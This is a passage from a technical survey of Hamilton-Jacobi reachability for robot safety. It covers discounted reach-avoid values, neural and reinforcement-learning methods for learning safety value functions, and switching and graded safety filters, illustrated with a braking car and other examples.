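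Stopping the calculation early can also give the wrong sign. For the stuck robot, the new update is V ← min{2, max{−1, γV}}. If V starts at 1, it equals γ^k after k updates. It converges to the correct value of 0 but is positive after any finite number of updates, so the robot appears able to arrive. Starting from −1 avoids this because V then rises towards 0 from below.

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) use this idea in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* to compute bounds that are valid whenever the program stops. They divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound on V that only rises. If the set of controls is finite, they also compute an upper bound that only falls. A cell is inside the reach-avoid set if its lower bound is positive, and outside if its upper bound is zero or negative. The program splits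 the cells it can't yet classify. The method assumes no disturbance. They tested it on five systems with up to five state variables.

If V is at least a positive v and r never exceeds R along permitted paths, then γ^t R must be at least v at the arrival time t. The system can therefore arrive within ln(R/v)/ln(1/γ) steps and keep a margin of at least v on the way. For x = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, with v = 0.024 and R = 1, this guarantees arrival within 371 steps, compared with the actual 273.

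Since late arrivals score less, the controller that maximises V tends to prefer early ones. A theorem in the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues guarantees that if two policies tie under γ, the one that arrives earlier scores higher under any new discount factor below both γ and V(x)/max r. At x = 0.4, the new factor would have to be below about 0.0024, because r is clipped at 10. A factor that low would reduce any value more than a few steps ahead to almost nothing. The preference may also appear at ordinary discount factors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

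### Why pure avoidance collapses

Without a target, the natural counterpart of the score is the smallest discounted margin, the infimum of γ^t l(x_t) over all t. A car parked 30 metres from the wall has discounted margins of 30, 30γ, 30γ² and so on, whose infimum is 0. Every state from which the controller can stay safe forever also gets a value of 0. The approaching car in the first section had values of 23.75 at 10 m/s and 5 at 20 m/s, and both become 0.

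The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues obtains the same result from the reach-avoid formula by setting r = −1 everywhere, so that no state is in the target. V is then never positive, and it equals 0 exactly on the safe set. The classification is still correct, but because V is flat throughout the safe set, it no longer gives a margin, an early warning or a direction in which to correct. Li and colleagues suggest using V as a control barrier function, but a controller inside the safe set could not use it to find which way the boundary lies.

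The usual safety threshold fails too. Accepting only states with a computed value of at least some positive e would reject every safe state if the computation were accurate. Lowering the threshold to −e would admit states where failure is unavoidable but far enough away. With γ = 0.9, a margin of −1 that occurs after 100 steps is discounted to about −0.00003.

In a reach-avoid problem, the target prevents this collapse inside the set, because the score stops at a finite time, when the factor γ^t is still positive. States that can stay safe forever but never reach the target, like those to the right of 0.5 in the example, do collapse to 0. A designer can sometimes avoid the collapse by turning an avoidance problem into a reach-avoid problem. If a car is safe once it stands still, the target can be "stop before the wall", and states from which the car can do so get positive values.

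### Continuous time, and staying in the target

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, replace γ^t with e^(−λt) and allow a disturbance. With the signs used here, their value solves

min{ l − V, max{ r − V, H(x, ∇V) − λV } } = 0.

The discount term −λV is zero where V = 0, so it does not move the boundary. In the 2018 formulation, the corresponding term was λ(L − Z), which equals λL at the boundary and moves it. The paper writes the two optimisations in H in the opposite order, which makes no difference in its test problem.

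The theorem states that V is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set for every λ > 0, if the target and the permitted region are open. V is also Lipschitz if λ exceeds L_f, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The paper assumes bounded speeds and bounded, Lipschitz functions r and l, but one step of the proof needs more. That step shows that the controller can get a positive score against each disturbance strategy and concludes that the infimum of these scores is positive. An infimum of positive numbers can be zero, and it is zero in a counterexample by Hirsch and colleagues, where the disturbance's possible velocities have a gap. The error is conservative, since the set where V is positive can only leave out states from which the controller would succeed.

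A simple test shows what happens when λ is too large. A point moves along a line at a speed of up to 1 and must reach the interval from −1 to 1 while staying between −2 and 2. It can succeed from every permitted state, but needs about 1 second, or 50 time steps, from states near ±2. The solver ended each run once the values had almost stopped changing, which took 85 steps with λ = 1, 28 with λ = 10 and 6 with λ = 100. The controller needs the intermediate solutions, and the runs with λ = 10 and 100 ended before the solver had stored enough of them. With λ = 100, the computed values near ±2 also had the wrong sign, even with a much tighter stopping rule, because numerical influence from neighbouring points outside the set outweighed the tiny true values inside it.

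They also tested a car with three state variables, a fixed speed, a limited turning rate and a disturbance. Raising λ from 1.5 to 10,000 cut the computation time from 76 seconds to 2. The computed sets agreed for λ between 1.5 and 3, but from 5 upwards the values oscillated near the obstacles. As a guideline, they recommend λ between L_f and 3L_f, or at most 1 if L_f = 0.

Following the slope of V doesn't guarantee arrival in finite time, so the controller uses finite-horizon solutions, which give the time needed to reach the target from each state. Because a reach-avoid value doesn't account for what happens after arrival, Li and colleagues also solve the problem of staying in the target. They compute a region inside the target where the controller can keep the system despite the disturbance, then use that region as the target of a second reach-avoid problem. The value of this second problem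 is positive at the states from which the system can safely reach the region and stay there. This requires that such a region exists and doesn't overlap the failure set.

### A running reward instead of a best moment

The formulation that Solanki and colleagues proposed in January 2026 keeps the set exact in another way. With the sign reversed to match the convention here, the controller earns a positive reward while it is inside an open target and nothing outside it. V is the largest discounted total:

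V(x) = the largest value, over controls, of the integral of e^(−λt) times the reward at x(t).

A path that enters an open set stays inside for at least a short time, so V is positive if the controller can enter the target before the horizon ends, and 0 otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning maximises discounted sums, so it can use this value without a special update. The theory assumes Lipschitz dynamics, a bounded, Lipschitz reward and no disturbance. For λ > 0, the update is a contraction, and solutions computed in small time steps converge to V.

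The size of V now depends on both the time spent in the target and the depth reached. This matters in the avoidance version, where the controller is penalized inside the failure set. Suppose a car hits a post 0.2 metres wide at 20 m/s, the penalty equals the depth inside the post, and the model lets the car drive through it. The car is inside for 0.01 seconds at an average depth of 0.05 metres, so its value is only −0.0005 even without discounting. The smallest margin along the same path is −0.1. Both numbers describe the same collision, but a network could easily miss the −0.0005.

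Solanki and colleagues tested the reaching version on a double integrator with a round target and compared the learned values with a grid solution. They treat reaching and avoiding as separate problems and don't cover reaching one set while avoiding another.

### An exact update for reaching or avoiding

In July 2026, the same group returned to measuring a path by its best and worst moments. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply the target function by e^(−λt) and derive the matching update. Each update simulates a short stretch of motion and compares the best discounted target value along it with the discounted value function at its end. The update is a contraction, and its fixed point also solves the corresponding differential equation.

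We again assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, the target function is bounded and Lipschitz, and there is no disturbance. Over an infinite horizon, V is Lipschitz if λ is at least L_f, and it remains continuous for any smaller positive λ.

For avoidance, the doomed states are those with V < 0. Over an infinite horizon the inequality must be strict, because all safe states have V = 0 and V ≤ 0 would include every state. Over a finite horizon T, the discount factor never falls below e^(−λT), so states that stay clear of failure have a positive value.

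El-Hajj and colleagues trained small networks on two problems. In the first, a double integrator had to reach a disc. The learned values were close to a grid solution, but every state can eventually reach the disc, so this test had no boundary to check. In the second, a car with a fixed speed and a limited turning rate had to avoid a disc. In a plot, the network's zero contour lined up with that of an undiscounted grid solution. With their settings, a car that can't avoid the disc hits it within about a second, so discounting shrinks the negative values only moderately. A problem in which failure takes much longer would be a harder test.

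They leave reach-avoid problems and disturbances to future work. They also note that their convergence proof covers the exact update and its version in small time steps, but not network training. Fitting a network after each update adds an error, and the combined procedure may no longer be a contraction.

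## How do neural networks learn the value function?

There are two main ways to train a neural network to represent V. The first penalises the network wherever it violates the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The second is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly moves the network's output towards an updated value, as in the discounted updates of the previous sections. Neither needs examples of correct values, which are hard to obtain for systems too large for a grid.

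### Training on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, used a network that takes a state x and a time t as inputs and returns V(x, t). In each training step, a program draws 65,000 random states, computes V and its slopes at each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

- The equation term is the size of min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) }, which is zero wherever the equation holds.
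- The boundary term is the size of V(x, T) − l(x), which is zero if V equals the margin at the final time.

The boundary term rules out the constant false solutions from the section on discounting, which satisfy this equation too.

The loss contains slopes, so the network has to match the slopes of V as well as its values. Most networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant on each piece and jump where pieces meet. For the car approaching a wall, with b = 8, a piecewise linear function with a kink every 5 m/s can match V to within 0.4 metres. But its slope in speed is wrong between the kinks, and ∂V/∂t + H, which should be zero, is off by up to 2.5 metres per second. Halving the spacing cuts the error in V to a quarter, but the error in ∂V/∂t + H only to half.

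DeepReach uses units that return the sine of their input. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the slopes vary as smoothly as the function itself. In a test with two vehicles, networks with three other kinds of units had mean squared errors about ten times as large. Accurate slopes also matter after training, because the safest control maximises ∇V·f.

The value at any time depends on the values at later times, so training works backwards from the final time T. The network first learns the margin at T. The range of sampled times then grows steadily until it covers the whole horizon.

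| Test problem | State variables | Training time (hours) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position and heading | 3 | 16 | 0.00019 |
| Two vehicles, separate positions and headings | 6 | 17 | 0.00021 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 | no exact solution |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 | no exact solution |

An error of 0.00019 corresponds to a typical deviation of 1.4 centimetres, in a problem where vehicles collide at a distance of 25 centimetres. In the three-variable test, the network put 0.43 per cent of states on the wrong side of the boundary. The first two rows describe the same game, and doubling the number of variables barely changed the computation required. Bansal and Tomlin conclude that the computation required depends on how complicated V is, and they don't expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

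The three-vehicle problem has one pursuer and two evaders. The older approach solved the game for each pair and combined the results, so it missed states where an evader can escape the pursuer only by hitting the other evader. The network's tube included these states. In a simulation started from one of them, the pursuer forced the evaders to collide.

### Building in the boundary condition

The balance between the two loss terms affects the result, and a network that gets the final margin slightly wrong carries the error back to earlier times. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the boundary term by writing

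V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t) O(x, t),

where O is the network's output. At t = T the second term vanishes, so V equals l whatever the network returns. Only the equation term is left, and there is no balance to choose.

The network also has less to learn. If the car is moving too fast to stop in the remaining s = T − t seconds, V = p − vs + bs²/2, so O = −v + bs/2. This is the negative of the car's average speed over that time, and it does not depend on the distance p. Similarly, in a cluttered room, l supplies the shapes of the obstacles.

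Researchers often compare networks by their *verified volume* when they have no exact solution to check against. They simulate the learned controller from random states and raise the threshold on V until, with high confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the states above it lead to failure. The verified volume is the share of the state space that remains above the threshold. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes the procedure, and a later section covers its guarantee.

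With a permitted failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the built-in boundary condition raised the verified volume from 41 to 61 per cent for a bicycle-like robot among five obstacles, and from 0.4 to 33 per cent for a rocket landing on a small pad. The gains were smaller for a simple walking model (44 to 51 per cent) and for three aircraft (62 to 69 per cent). The factor T − t is needed to fix the final values. Singh and colleagues also tried V = l + O, which omits it, and this did worse than the original DeepReach on three of the four problems.

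### Labels from simulated trajectories

Even with an exact boundary, training a network on the equation alone can produce a poor approximation of V, because the equation relates V only to its own slopes. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this with a drone that moves only up and down and must avoid the floor and the ceiling. The problem has two state variables and one fixed parameter, so a grid method solves it easily. The network trained on the equation alone had a mean squared error of 7.81, and its safe set was far too large, with no part of it passing verification.

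They added approximate values from *model predictive control*, which plans by simulating many possible futures. For each chosen state, the program does the following:

1. It generates 100 random variations of a control sequence and simulates each one.
2. It keeps the sequence whose smallest margin is largest.
3. It repeats the search around that sequence, ten times in all, and records the best smallest margin as a label for V.

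Every state along the best path also gets a label, without extra simulation. A simulated control sequence can't do better than the optimal one, so a label from a full simulation can only be too low, apart from errors due to the time step. For long horizons, the program searches only the next 0.2 seconds and uses the network's value estimate for the rest.

With 300 starting states, which took about a second to process, the drone's error fell to 0.009. The verified volume was 24.6 per cent, close to the true safe set's 26.2 per cent. Training on labels alone was not enough, even with 10 million labels.

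| System | State variables | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a parameter | 0 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3 | 43.0 | 93.7 |

The last three columns show verified volumes in per cent, for a permitted failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Without gradual growth of the horizon, the verified volume was zero for the two larger systems.

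Feng and colleagues also solved a 40-variable problem in about three hours, less time than they needed for the seven-variable racing car. The method doesn't handle disturbances because its labels come from a search over controls only. Accounting for a worst-case disturbance would require a second search, over disturbances, that works against the first.

### Systems without a formula

The equation term requires H, which requires a formula for the dynamics. Many robots have only a simulator, which returns the next state for a given state and control. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, estimate H from such a simulator. For a given state and slope ∇V, they try many controls, divide each change in the state by the time step to get a velocity, and keep the largest value of ∇V times that velocity. A second network learns these maxima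 and supplies H during training.

If the control enters the dynamics linearly, the best control lies at a corner of the permitted range, so a few simulations per state suffice and the second network is unnecessary. If it enters nonlinearly, trying only the corners underestimates H and gives a conservative safe set. This happened with a simulated car that skids under full braking and full steering. With a permitted failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the corner method classified 10.3 per cent of states as unsafe, compared with 4.3 per cent for the method with a second network.

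### Comparing next states instead of slopes

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, from September 2026, avoids slopes. It can use the undiscounted update from the section on discounting because the horizon is finite and the values at its end are known.

To find the best control, the program takes one component at a time, simulates a step with it at its upper limit and another with it at its lower limit, and compares V at the two next states. It does the same for the disturbance. A policy network learns to imitate the better choices. Half of the targets for V come from simulating these choices for one step, and the other half from simulating the learned policies for several steps.

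The program divides the horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. Once it has trained a network, it freezes that network and uses it as the boundary condition for the preceding window.

The time step must suit the accuracy of the network. At 20 m/s, full braking instead of none for 0.1 seconds changes the car's V by about 2 metres, so a network error of 0.1 metres is unlikely to reverse the ranking of the two actions. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the difference is only 0.02 metres, and the same error could reverse the ranking. But steps that are too long distort the dynamics. In tests with two cars passing a stranded one, the success rate was 82 per cent with a step of 0.025 seconds, at least 93 per cent with steps between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, and 79 per cent with a step of 0.3 seconds.

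This is the same ten-variable DeepReach problem, but with a horizon of 8 seconds, which forces one car to yield early. From typical traffic positions, the gradient-free method succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 per cent for the 2025 method with simulated labels. The gradient-free method was also the only one with a nonempty verified set for a 13-variable quadrotor flying through a gate.

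The largest test had 80 variables, one of them uncontrolled and influencing the other 79. The mean squared error was 0.023, hardly better than the 0.026 of the 2025 method. The problem is also easier than a general 80-variable problem, because it splits into 79 problems with two variables each. This split makes an exact solution available for comparison.

For a racing car, the network's inputs were a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the track and the car's own motion. The researchers trained the network on 20 simulated tracks, adapted it to smaller tracks, and then used it to filter the commands of a physical model car on a new track. The car completed ten laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, it collided three times in the first lap. A laptop did the computing, and external cameras measured the car's position, so the test did not cover errors in onboard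 sensing.

The method assumes that control and disturbance enter the dynamics linearly. It also considers only extreme controls, although in discrete time a moderate control is sometimes better. Without a disturbance, this restriction can make V too low but never too high, and the gap closes as the time step shrinks.

### Actor, critic and adversary

Reinforcement learning needs neither a formula for the dynamics nor the slopes of V in the state. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train three networks in simulation:

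- The *critic* estimates the safety value of a state after a given control and disturbance.
- The *fallback actor* chooses the control and learns to raise the critic's estimate.
- The *adversary* chooses the disturbance and learns to lower it.

The actor and the adversary play many simulated games, and the program stores each state, the two actions and the next state. It then moves the critic's estimate towards the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation, using the two policies' choices in place of the maximum and minimum. Next it adjusts both policies using the new critic and repeats the cycle. Hsu and colleagues also rank saved policies on a leaderboard by playing them against each other, so a policy that beats only its latest opponent doesn't rank highest.

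A poor fallback actor tends to make the learned value too low, which is conservative, while a poor adversary makes it too high. In the wet-road example, an adversary that had learned to reduce braking by only 1 m/s² instead of 2 would raise the value at 20 m/s from −3.3 to +1.4, so a car that cannot stop in time would look safe.

The test system was a simulated racing car with five state variables, few enough for a grid solution to serve as a reference. The learned policy usually kept the car safe but sometimes failed. The car had no failures when a filter simulated the fallback policy before accepting each action, even against the grid solution's worst-case disturbance. The safety guarantee therefore comes from the filter's check, which a later section examines, and not from the critic.

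Training three networks at once can be unstable because each one's target depends on the other two. *MAGICS* (2024) updates each network in a way that accounts for how the others will respond. It proves local convergence, meaning that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

### Targets that cover many steps

Another weakness of the one-step update is that a failure 100 steps away affects a state's value only after 100 successive updates, each of which adds some error. In λ-reachability, published in June 2026, Chen and colleagues look many steps ahead in each update. They learn the value of a given policy and don't train a controller.

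For each state in a recorded run, the method draws a random number of steps n. The chance of adding another step is λ, which here has nothing to do with the discount rate of earlier sections, so n averages 1/(1 − λ). With the signs used here, the target is

min{ l(x_t), l(x_{t+1}), …, l(x_{t+n−1}), b }.

With probability δⁿ, b is the network's current value at x_{t+n}. Otherwise, b is an upper bound on the margin, so it does not affect the minimum.

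Only b depends on the current network, and it often drops out, so errors shrink quickly. The average update multiplies the largest error by at most (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). For λ = δ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.5, so four updates reduce the error at least tenfold. The one-step discounted update with γ = 0.99 can need 230 updates for the same reduction.

Dropping b can hide a later failure, so the error in the value is still upwards, but smaller than before. On the earlier path, where the margin is 1 before the failure and −2 after it, the value has the wrong sign 228 or more steps before the failure when λ = δ = 0.99 and n has no limit. With the one-step equation and γ = 0.99, the sign is wrong at 110 or more steps.

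Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. In simulation, the robot had to balance on flat and rough ground and dodge obstacles. They pushed the real robot or threw balls at it. The table gives the percentage of states that the network classified as safe although the robot later failed.

| Task | One-step discounted | λ = 0.99 | Trained on outcomes of whole runs |
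|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Balance on rough ground, simulated | 59.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Avoiding obstacles, simulated | 60.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Balance on flat ground, real robot | 45.2 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Avoiding balls, real robot | 72.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

The last column is for reference, because outcomes of whole runs are rarely available outside controlled tests. With λ = 0, which uses only one-step targets, the results were almost as bad as in the first column. This suggests that the longer targets account for most of the improvement.

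All the networks were trained in simulation. On the real robot, those trained with λ = 0.99 still missed 20 to 31 per cent of these states. For balance, those trained with λ = 0.5 missed slightly fewer, 18.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that long targets rely on predictable motion, which noisy sensor readings disrupt.

### How the routes compare

The gradient-free method has a column of its own because it combines features of both routes.

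| | Training on the equation | Gradient-free method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | Formula, or a simulator that can start from any state | Simulator that can start from any state, with linear effect of control and disturbance | Simulator, or recorded runs if the policy is fixed |
| Slopes of V in the state | Must be accurate | Not needed | Not needed |
| Typical failures | Small loss with a wrong V, ripples near sharp boundaries | Wrong comparisons if the time step is too short or too long | Unstable training, slow spread of distant failures, weak adversary |
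| Largest test described here | 80 state variables | 80 state variables, or an image with about 16,000 pixels | Humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom |

Training with the equation did better in direct comparisons. Chilakamarri and colleagues also simulated a four-legged robot, compressing its state to eight variables. With a permitted failure rate of 0.1 per cent, their method classified 8 per cent of states as unsafe after 2.5 hours of training, while two versions of the one-step update classified 31 and 34 per cent as unsafe after 7 hours. In the 80-variable problem, ISAACS had a mean squared error of 5.9, more than 200 times that of the other two methods.

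These results call for some caution because researchers who develop equation-based methods ran both comparisons. Neither comparison included a baseline with the multi-step targets of λ-reachability, which address one of the main weaknesses of the one-step update. Equation-based methods also have no comparable test on systems like the humanoid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* acknowledges that sampling the whole state space, as its method does, scales poorly to tasks with many variables and frequent contact. Reinforcement learning draws its states from simulated or recorded runs, which concentrate on situations the robot can reach.

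### Small average errors and wrong signs

In the simulated obstacle task, mean squared error was a poor guide to how many of the states that led to failure a network would miss. The one-step method had a mean squared error of 0.18 and missed 60.5 per cent of these states. With λ = 0.99, the error was 0.13 and the network missed 6.1 per cent. With λ = 0.95, the error was even lower, at 0.12, but the network missed 9.2 per cent.

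One reason a network with a small average error can still get the sign of V wrong is that the average counts all states equally, while small errors can change the sign only where V is close to zero. Suppose a network for the braking car covers distances up to 100 metres. Its output is exact except where the true value is within 1 metre of zero, where it is 1 metre too high. At any given speed, this affects at most 2 per cent of distances, so the average error is at most 2 centimetres. But if the car brakes only when the network's output reaches zero, the true value is already −1, and the car hits the wall at 4 m/s.

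Such errors also matter more in use than in training. Training samples come from the whole state space, but a safety filter often operates near the boundary, because it lets the nominal controller keep control until the value is low.

Another problem with the first route is that the loss measures how far the network violates the equation, not how far V is from the true value function. The false solution W for the windy corridor, from the section on continuity, violates the equation only at its kinks. Randomly drawn states almost never land exactly on a kink, so W would have a loss of zero despite its wrong sign on the centre line. A smooth network approximating W would round off the kinks and violate the equation in narrow strips around them, and the narrower the strips, the smaller the average loss. W is too cautious, but the vertical drone's network made the opposite error and accepted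 doomed states.

Verification exposes such errors because it depends on the worst states rather than the average. For the robot among five obstacles, DeepReach's tube had 92 per cent of the true volume and the version with the built-in boundary had 95 per cent. The verified safe volumes differed much more, at 41 and 61 per cent. Singh and colleagues suspect that the cause is the narrow gaps between obstacles, where V is hard to learn. Large errors there raise the threshold for every state, including those where the network is accurate.

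Feng and colleagues also target these errors directly in a final training stage, which increases the penalty wherever the network returns a positive value but the simulated label is negative. This raised the racing car's verified volume from 67 to 76 per cent but made almost no difference for the quadrotor.

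## How does the value function correct a learned controller?

A safety filter can use the safety value V to decide when to change the nominal controller's action. The filter doesn't depend on how the nominal controller works, so that controller can be a neural network that is still learning. A switching filter applies the nominal controller's action until V is almost zero, then switches to the fallback policy. A graded filter intervenes earlier by limiting how fast V may fall.

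### Switching to the fallback policy

The switching filter applies the nominal action while V is above a threshold ε and the fallback action otherwise. If V is exact and the filter reacts instantly, ε = 0 is enough to keep the system safe, even if the nominal actions are random.

Suppose that the car from the first section approaches the wall at 20 m/s and its nominal controller holds that speed. The filter does nothing until the car is 25 metres from the wall, where V = 0 and only full braking can still prevent a collision. It then brakes at the full 8 m/s², and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

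This leaves no margin for delay. If the filter checks V every 0.1 seconds, V can fall by 2 metres between checks. The car may then start braking at V = −2 and hit the wall at 5.7 m/s. A threshold of ε = 2 covers this delay, but it stops the car from coming within 2 metres of the wall at any speed, which rules out some parking spaces. Errors in a learned V also require a threshold, and a later section explains how to choose it from data.

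In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) saw both problems in a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles. With ε = 0, the switching filter let the blimp clip the obstacles slightly, because the grid and the time steps delayed the handover until V was already negative. The commands also jumped between their limits. On a wheeled robot, a threshold of 0.05 prevented collisions, but the robot still turned as sharply as it could whenever the fallback policy took over.

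They also tested a variant that, at the boundary, replaces the nominal action with the closest one that keeps V from falling. This made the commands smoother for the blimp and the robot. It would make no difference to the car, because only full braking keeps its V from falling.

### Protecting a robot while it learns

Because a switching filter accepts any nominal controller, it can protect a robot during trial-and-error learning. The 2014 paper *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* tried this on a quadrotor drone. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to arbitrary learning algorithms.

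Nobody knows at the start how wrong the robot's model is, so the framework treats the model error as a disturbance and estimates it during operation:

1. The robot records how its motion differs from the model's prediction.
2. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates a function together with its uncertainty, gives a 95 per cent interval for the disturbance at each state.
3. The program recomputes V for the worst disturbance within these intervals.
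4. The filter uses the new V. It also intervenes if recent observations reduce confidence in the model.

In the wet-road example, the brakes might decelerate the car at anything from 6 to 8 m/s², so the car had a value of −3.3 when it was 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s. If data narrow the range to 7.5 to 8 m/s², the value rises to +3.3, and the filter accepts a state that it previously rejected.

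In one experiment in the 2017 preprint, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. In another flight, the researchers introduced a strong external disturbance, and the quadrotor retreated from it safely. However, the 95 per cent interval applies to each state separately, so the chance that the disturbance stays within its range for a whole flight may be lower than 95 per cent.

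In *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017), Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt developed a similar method that doesn't use a reachability calculation. It also uses a Gaussian process and expands a certified safe region as data comes in, but they tested it only in simulation.

### Limiting how fast the value falls

The graded filter chooses the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies

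V(next state) ≥ α V(current state)

against the worst disturbance, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the filter requires only that the next state is safe. With α = 1, V may never fall.

If V is the undiscounted value and the current state is safe, at least one action always meets this condition. The undiscounted value satisfies V(x) = min{l(x), max V(next state)}, so the best next value is at least V(x). If V(x) is not negative, it is also at least αV(x), so the fallback action meets the condition. After n steps, the value is at least αⁿ times the starting value, so it never becomes negative.

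A discounted V may not have this property. On the earlier path with margins 1, 2 and then −2 forever, the 2019 equation with γ = 0.5 gave the first state a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 0. No action at the first state satisfies the condition for any α above 0.

The argument also holds only if the horizon is long enough that extending it doesn't change V. A filter that always used a one-second horizon would assign a value of +10 to the car at 24 m/s, even though the car can no longer stop in time.

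In continuous time, the condition becomes dV/dt ≥ −κV, where κ is the largest permitted rate of decrease relative to V. For time steps of length Δt, α = e^(−κΔt). This makes V a control barrier function, except that V can have kinks, where it is not differentiable. Many papers write γ for κ, but this γ is unrelated to the discount factor.

For the car, braking at u m/s² makes V change at the rate −v(1 − u/b), so the filter requires

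u ≥ b(1 − κV/v).

With κ = 1 per second, the filter starts to brake a car moving at 20 m/s when V = 20, at which point the car is 45 metres from the wall. The table compares the two filters from that point.

| Time (s) | Switching: distance (m) | Switching: braking (m/s²) | Graded: distance (m) | Graded: braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 8 | 26 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
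| 3 | 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 6.5 |

The graded filter starts braking 20 metres earlier and never uses more than about 6.5 m/s². The car then approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it. With κ = 4, braking starts at 30 metres, and as κ grows the filter behaves more like the switching filter. With κ = 0, the filter does not allow the car to move towards the wall at all.

In Borquez and colleagues' blimp simulation, the graded filter kept the blimp from hitting any obstacles. The blimp took a long, winding route to its goal with κ = 0.75 and passed close to the obstacles with κ = 4. On the wheeled robot, lowering κ from 2 to 0.5 increased the clearance but made the commands less smooth. Borquez and colleagues recommend the graded filter with a large κ.

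### Finding the closest safe action

The graded filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. This is easy if the dynamics are linear in the control and the disturbance:

f(x, u, d) = a(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d.

Substituting this into dV/dt ≥ −κV gives g·u + c ≥ 0, where

- g = Gᵀ∇V measures how strongly each control raises V;
- c = ∇V·a + κV + the minimum over d of ∇V·Ed collects everything that doesn't depend on the control.

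The filter then minimises |u − u_nom|², where u_nom is the nominal action, subject to this inequality and the physical limits on u. The objective is quadratic and the inequality is linear, so if the limits are also linear, this is a *quadratic programme*, which standard solvers can solve quickly enough for real-time control.

If the limits on u don't matter, the answer has a simple formula. When g·u_nom + c is at least zero, the nominal action is already acceptable. Otherwise, the shortest way to the permitted region is along g, and the length of the step follows from setting the constraint to zero:

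u = u_nom − (g·u_nom + c) g / |g|².

For the car, g = v/b and c = −v + κV. With u_nom = 0, the formula gives u = b(1 − κV/v), as above.

The margin l can't always replace V in this programme. For the car, l = p, and the distance p changes at the rate −v whatever the brakes do at that instant, so g = 0. With κ = 1, the condition is v ≤ p. A car at 20 m/s first violates this condition 20 metres from the wall, when it is too late to stop.

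### Flat spots and kinks

The formula divides by |g|², so errors in V have large effects where g is small. Suppose a network underestimates the car's V by 5 centimetres and κ = 1. At 20 m/s, the error adds 0.02 m/s² to the required braking. At 0.1 m/s, it adds 4 m/s², so a slowly rolling car could brake hard unnecessarily.

Where g is exactly zero, the control has no immediate effect on V. This is harmless if c is positive, for example where clipping has made V flat. If c is negative, no action satisfies the constraint. With an exact V this can't happen at a safe state where the gradient exists, but it can happen with a learned V.

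Kinks in V cause a different problem. Borquez and colleagues describe a car that is driving straight at an obstacle and can avoid it only by turning hard left or hard right. V is lowest at this heading and rises on both sides, so averaging the two slopes gives zero, as if steering had no effect. In their simulation, the car avoided the obstacle with either one-sided slope. It also avoided the obstacle when a smooth network replaced the grid solution, because the network's unsafe region was slightly larger than the true one.

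Kinks that point upwards can make an unsafe function look valid. Suppose that a conveyor belt carries a robot towards an edge 1 metre away at 1 m/s, and the robot can only move sideways, at up to 2 m/s. Let x be the distance the belt has carried it and y its distance from the centre line, with a sign for the side, and consider

h = 1 − x − |y|.

Away from the centre line, moving towards it raises h by 2 per second while the belt lowers h by 1, so h can rise. The function therefore meets the barrier condition everywhere except on the centre line. But once the robot is on that line, it can't raise h, and the belt carries it over the edge. Randomly drawn test states would almost never reveal the problem, as with the false solution W in the previous section.

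### Building the permitted decrease into the value

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, include the permitted decrease in the definition of the value. Their *control barrier-value function* is

B(x) = the largest value, over controls and against the worst disturbance, of the minimum of e^(κτ) l(x(τ)) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T.

This is the opposite of discounting, because later margins count for more. A positive margin that shrinks no faster than e^(−κτ) doesn't lower B. Like the factors γ^t in reach-avoid problems, e^(κτ) doesn't change the sign of a margin, so the safe set stays exact for every κ. With κ = 0, B is the ordinary value V. In the notation of the earlier sections, B solves

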